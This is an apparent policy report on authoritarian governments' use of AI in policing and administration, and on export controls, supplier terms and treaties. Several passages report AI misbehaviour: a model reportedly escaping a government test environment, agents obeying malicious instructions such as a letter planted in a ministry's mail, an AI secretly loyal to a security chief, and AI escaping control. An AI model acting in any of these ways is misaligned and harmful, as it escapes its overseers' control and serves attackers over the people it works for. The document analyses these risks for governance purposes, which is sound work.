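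Censorship also applies to the models that officials use. Under the guidelines, departments should use, for common tasks such as drafting, only commercial models that developers have filed with the internet regulator. They should also vet training data, drawing on the news media's experience in reviewing content, and decide which questions a model must refuse. Yet the guidelines recommend using AI to find out whether a policy has worked, and a censored model is poorly suited to that task.

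The regulator also tells departments to avoid "digital formalism", such as forcing staff to use AI or buying it to look advanced, evidently because it expects some officials to adopt AI for show. The UAE, by contrast, judges its officials on how quickly they adopt AI agents.

The guidelines don't exempt the police, but they leave AI in classified systems to the national secrecy authority, so much of the work of state security probably falls outside their ordinary rules. The guidelines don't mention the army.

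### Agents and the last word

AI agents are harder to keep in a supportive role because they can act by themselves. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Even for the last kind, users keep the final say and the right to know what the agent decides.

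The user who holds the right to know and the final say may be the police. A longer translation in AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) includes plans for public safety agents that recognise abnormal behaviour, warn of possible threats and help to handle them. If such an agent flags a man at a railway station, both rights belong to the police who run it, not to him.

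A final say also does little good if it comes too late. If an agent stops a passenger from boarding and an officer reverses the decision the next morning, the passenger has still missed the flight. The guidelines would protect people better if they required approval before an agent did anything hard to undo.

In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where developers may offer agents, and to oversee those agents through filing, testing and recalls. The ministries also support mandatory standards for public safety. Geopolitechs expects agents for government approvals, courts and public security to face much stricter checks than office assistants. For now the document is mostly a plan, in which the ministries tell officials to "explore" many uses that they might later restrict.

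Many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control are exaggerated, Geopolitechs reports, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. This is a good argument against scenarios in which an agent has unlimited resources, but the limits can fail. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times. Shutting down an agent is also much easier for a company testing it than for a ministry that has dismissed the staff it replaced.

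### Xi's statement and Chen's article

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, said that AI should "always remain under human control". The statement doesn't settle which humans should have that control or how much officials may delegate to AI.

Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article about a different danger, that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, makes clear that Chen meant hostile use, but its headline does not mention adversaries. The Straits Times includes Chen's warning about American hacking models in its article on AI escaping human control, so readers could easily confuse the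 two dangers.

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describes how hostile groups could spread political rumours with fake text and video, how foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and how Chinese users might leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. Chen called for a platform to monitor AI risks and for faster legislation. In this account, he does not suggest that China's own surveillance systems might mislead its leaders.

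His ministry had already come closer to that worry in August 2025, when it warned that false or biased training data could make AI models unreliable as China used them more widely. It cited research on contamination as low as 0.01%, or one false text in 10,000 (Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). The warning concerned error or sabotage in systems that China relies on, not AI seizing power.

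Brian Tse, who runs an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told AFP that the government sees AI as something like electricity or the car, useful and manageable through regulation (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). He added that recent incidents had made the risks a higher priority. Both points fit China's rules, which suggest that its leaders fear a loss of control enough to plan for it, but not enough to keep AI out of policing or administration.

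### Safeguards in the UAE, Kazakhstan and Russia

The UAE has fewer published safeguards for its much faster programme. The most useful is probably the planned control tower, because it would record what agents do, which is a stronger safeguard than a general promise of human control. The Emirati AI minister both promotes AI and oversees its use. Similarly, the Chinese agencies that wrote the guidelines on agents also want agents to be more widely used.

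Kazakhstan has been more willing than China to give AI formal authority. Its state investment fund gave its AI system, SKAI, a vote on the board, whereas China's top court does not let AI decide even minor cases. The difference in AI's actual influence may be small, because the other directors can outvote SKAI and a busy Chinese judge may approve whatever the software suggests.

Russia does not have even a duty to keep records, as Nikolay Glukhin found when he challenged his arrest in the Moscow metro. He won at the European Court of Human Rights in July 2023, but Russia had stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights almost ten months earlier, so the ruling gave him little means of changing what the Moscow police did.

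### Who could enforce the rules

China's rules would require more record-keeping than Russia's, but someone still has to enforce them.

| Chinese document | Who should follow it | Police, state security and the army | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinion, 2022 | Courts | Not covered | Judges answer for their decisions; no specific penalty for relying on AI |
| Safety framework, 2024 | Developers, suppliers and users | Covers public safety users, with no separate rules for state security or the army | None stated |
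| Guidelines on language models, 2025 | Government departments | Law enforcement is an approved use; the secrecy authority handles classified systems | None stated |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Developers, platforms and users | Public safety is an approved use | Possible recall of faulty products |

Most recorded enforcement concerns people outside the government. In 2025 a maritime court in Xiamen ordered lawyers in civil proceedings to disclose their use of AI, according to the Oxford atlas. The Supreme People's Court has since issued guidance on AI disputes, including those over deepfakes, unfair pricing and self-driving car accidents (Lv (2026), in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*).

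No Chinese police force or ministry appears to have been publicly punished for relying too heavily on AI. The closest case is that of the Zhengzhou officials, who were punished for misusing health codes. The party may have disciplined others in secret, but secret punishments do little to show other officials that a rule is serious.

A woman AFP interviewed in Shanghai argued that companies would never restrict themselves. Security services wouldn't either. In a country with independent courts, a wrongly detained man might force the police to produce their logs, and a newspaper might publish them. In China the party controls both the courts and the press, so he has to rely on someone inside the system wanting to see the logs.

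China's Communist Party may well want to act against an AI that threatened its leaders, since it has held power for more than 75 years partly by preventing any one agency from becoming too strong. The leaders could do so without waiting for a lawsuit or an election. The government dropped most health code checks at once in December 2022, whereas Australia took years to end Robodebt. If the threat to the leadership were visible, the party's own interest could be a stronger safeguard than a law.

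That interest is much weaker when the victims are ordinary people. When the platform in Xinjiang produced long lists of people, leaders asked for more intensive checks, not for an estimate of how many of those listed were harmless. Even when the party itself is threatened, leaders can't act quickly if police chiefs, or the software itself, hide the software's failures from them.

An AI can be under human control without being under the party's control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe an AI's secret loyalty to a security chief as one route to a coup. Such an AI would remain under human control throughout, and it could satisfy Xi's words by following every instruction its user gave.

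The leadership could reduce this danger by giving the records of AI decisions to a body outside the police, such as the party's discipline commission, and letting it test the software with invented cases. That body would need engineers who understood the country's most sensitive systems, and it would need access to those systems. The party would then have to ensure that those engineers were loyal too.

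## What outside governments and suppliers can restrict

China's rules on AI work only if someone inside the system wants to enforce them. Foreign governments and companies can act from outside the system by refusing to sell, attaching conditions to a sale or cutting off a service. A refusal matters only if the buyer can't get the same thing elsewhere.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and when

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mainly for facial recognition. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

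Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies bought more of this technology on average than autocracies and weak democracies did (18.2 deals against 8.5), probably because they were richer. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China (2.2 deals against 1.6) and less from the United States (0.8 against 2.4).

The economists compared these sales with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots, and adjusted for GDP and distance to separate the effect of politics from that of wealth. Relative to that benchmark, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

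Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when their unrest rose by one standard deviation. This result is less certain than the one about who buys, because the estimates fall just on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Police forces inside China also buy surveillance AI after unrest.

The economists also tested whether the purchases helped regimes survive. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would still appear about one time in nine. The economists suggest that a government set on keeping power may both buy cameras and undermine elections. Elections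 also got worse, though less clearly, in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, so the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's nationality.

The data come largely from deals that companies announced, so they miss secret ones, and they end before language models became common.

### Export controls on cameras and chips

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List because of repression in Xinjiang. They were 20 police and government bodies and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. American suppliers need a licence to sell a listed organisation goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules, and the government can refuse to grant one.

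The list restricts what these companies can buy, but doesn't stop them from selling cameras to other governments. The listing clearly did not cripple Hikvision, whose revenue grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

Three of the 23 American companies in the data that Beraja and colleagues collected had published bans on some of their own facial recognition sales. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments and Google's covered all governments. China's sales already leaned towards autocracies before the first ban in 2018, though less strongly than afterwards. The bans therefore did not create China's market and are unlikely to close it.

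In 2021 the European Union tightened its rules on exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. An exporter may need a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the control list if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression. But the rule covers only items specially designed for *covert* surveillance, so a company could argue that it excludes a visible street camera. Later EU guidance does accept that the rule sometimes covers facial recognition.

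Advanced chips are easier to control than cameras because few companies can make them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. In November 2026 it also acted against Chinese customers who rent computing power in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes how buyers get round the chip controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others with helping to smuggle servers worth more than €2.5 billion to Chinese customers through front companies in Southeast Asia. Once the chips run on a network with no internet connection, the United States can't monitor them remotely.

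Controls still make AI more expensive for weaker regimes. Russia pays a premium for smuggled chips, and by May 2026 it had connected only about 7% of its 15 million surveillance cameras to AI. Sanctions may be only part of the reason for this low share. The Insider also describes Pauk, a system commissioned by Russia's security service, the FSB, to identify activists and forecast protests from news reports. The project failed because the contractor, a company connected to former senior officials, could not build the system.

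Chip controls are also badly suited to stopping police surveillance. Matching faces takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, so a shortage of the best chips will slow language model training first.

### China's draft controls

In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology behind AI agents that serve national defence or "core government affairs", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

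The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This distinction could increase China's leverage, because a foreign interior ministry that installs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing, while one that rents access can lose it the same day. The draft would add only limited leverage, though, because it exempts technology that is already public and would make open-source exports easier to license.

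### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't revoke their access.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. The United States put one of them, Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. Thirteen months later, Zhipu released GLM-5, an open-weight model compatible with Chinese-made Huawei chips. It scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. The listing did not stop Zhipu from building the model or stop foreign governments from downloading it.

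Export controls still have some effect. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and a government still needs chips to run them. One server might be enough for a police station to search its files, but transcribing every phone call in a country would take a great many servers.

Open weights protect a government from being cut off, but not from flaws in the model. According to Remler, agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Remler is concerned about the danger to the United States, but a dictatorship that used such agents would have the same problem. If an agent read a ministry's incoming mail, an attacker might be able to give it orders by sending a letter.

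### What suppliers forbid and what they can switch off

American AI companies forbid many of the uses that would appeal most to an authoritarian government. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred live facial recognition by police in public places, social scoring, and predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. They also required human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as policing and migration. Anthropic's policy has barred predictive policing and censorship on a government's behalf, though the company can make exceptions for selected government agencies. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate.

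A supplier can enforce such terms only if it learns of a breach. The Insider reports that in February 2026 OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI could see the requests because they passed through its service. But the people behind the campaign also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which OpenAI does not control.

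Microsoft had to rely on journalists in a similar case. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's services the next month. By then the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere. Reporters would be less likely to discover such a system in a country without a free press.

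A supplier may also have to restrict services because of another government's sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in India, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

How much power outsiders have depends on where the model runs and who owns it.

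| What the government uses | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|
| A foreign company's model over the internet | Cut it off at once, change its answers, see the requests |
| A foreign company's closed model in a local data centre | Withhold updates and support, and possibly end access |
| An open-weight model on its own foreign-made chips | Withhold new chips and spare parts |
| An open-weight model on its own domestic chips | Very little, unless the model has a hidden flaw |

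A quiet change to the model could be worse for the government than losing access to it. A ministry would notice within minutes if its permit system stopped working, but it might never notice an update that made the system slightly more likely to approve applications from the supplier's home country, especially if the ministry no longer employed anyone who could check the decisions.

The United Arab Emirates therefore has good reason to want its own infrastructure. It plans to keep most federal AI agents on secure government systems, and Abu Dhabi's permit project with OpenAI runs in local data centres. The UAE has also developed its own open-weight models, Falcon.

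A government that owns its data centres can still depend on foreigners. The most powerful American chips have needed a US export licence, and Washington has used that power before. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE may therefore become more dependent on the American government even as it relies less on any one software company.

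### Treaties that mostly bind other countries

International law adds little to these restrictions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. A security service would probably claim that exemption for the systems that matter most here. Neither Russia, which the Council expelled in 2022, nor China has signed the treaty.

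The EU's AI Act has more specific bans. Since February 2025, it has prohibited social scoring, predicting crime solely from someone's profile, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The act protects people in the EU, so a European company can still build a banned system and sell it to a dictatorship, unless export rules stop it.

The bans can be hard to apply even inside the EU. In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, which V-Dem then classed as an autocracy, let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Lawyers disagreed about whether this broke the act, because its ban covers live identification and the police could search recorded pictures instead. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police decided not to punish them, perhaps more because of the crowd's size than because of the act.

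### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made narrower promises about military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no means of verification and doesn't cover the systems that inform that decision. A leader could keep the promise and still order a nuclear strike because a modern version of RYAN, the KGB's computer model for detecting an American attack, indicated that missiles were coming.

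At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

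The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean very little. The duty officers of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, would count as involved even if they only followed a procedure.

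Broader rules look unlikely for now. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Whether to help a dictatorship make its AI safe

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could protect people in other countries, but it could also make repression more reliable.

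The best argument for helping China make its AI systems more reliable is that some failures would spread to other countries. A false warning could start a war, and an AI agent that escaped its operators could attack computers anywhere. The Chinese army and police are already adopting AI, so refusing to help would only leave them with less reliable systems.

Governments may be suspicious of foreign AI safety tools, since whoever supplies them could gain leverage. There is a precedent in nuclear security. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan, then under the military ruler Pervez Musharraf, guard its nuclear weapons. Washington did not share its most advanced locking technology, and Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

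The argument against helping an authoritarian state make its AI more accurate is that accuracy helps secret police find opponents. If police are looking for ten opponents among a million people, a system that is right 99% of the time produces about 10,000 false alarms. Police who can investigate only 200 people will probably find no opponents. If foreign experts help cut false alarms to one in every 10,000 innocent people, the system flags about 110 people, and the police can investigate them all. They would investigate about half as many innocent people as before, but they would find nearly every opponent and could destroy the opposition.

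More obedient AI has a similar drawback, because it would not stop fighting for a ruler as Romania's soldiers did in 1989.

Safety methods can also serve censorship directly. A technique that trains a model to refuse to give bomb instructions can also train it to refuse questions about Tiananmen Square. Remler argues that China's AI rules are "an instrument of political control" rather than safety rules in the Western sense, and notes that the 2025 safety framework listed challenges to the social order among its risks. Remler's description fits much of the system but not all of it, because the same series of frameworks also deals with AI escaping human control.

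Foreign help may not even achieve its own aims. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for oversight procedures without meaningful enforcement. A police force could use foreign advice to write an impressive manual on human review and still let officers approve every name on a list.

Outsiders can resolve much of the disagreement by distinguishing between kinds of help. Making a system better at choosing people to arrest mainly serves repression, while testing whether a model can hack its way out of a secure network doesn't help the police find anyone and mainly protects everyone else. The incident channel is also one of the safer forms of help, as long as both sides use it to report accidents and not to exchange information about dissidents.

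Requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force could make an accidental attack less likely and keep someone in place who might refuse to fire on a crowd. That person would need enough time and information to decide, and protection from punishment for refusing. A dictator would have good reason to allow the time and information for decisions about nuclear weapons, but hardly any reason to protect riot police who refuse to fire.

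Outsiders could also encourage governments to practise working without their AI. This would keep experienced staff in their jobs and make a sudden failure less dangerous to other countries. But it would also help those governments withstand attacks by opponents such as the hackers who reportedly paralysed Russia's draft database.
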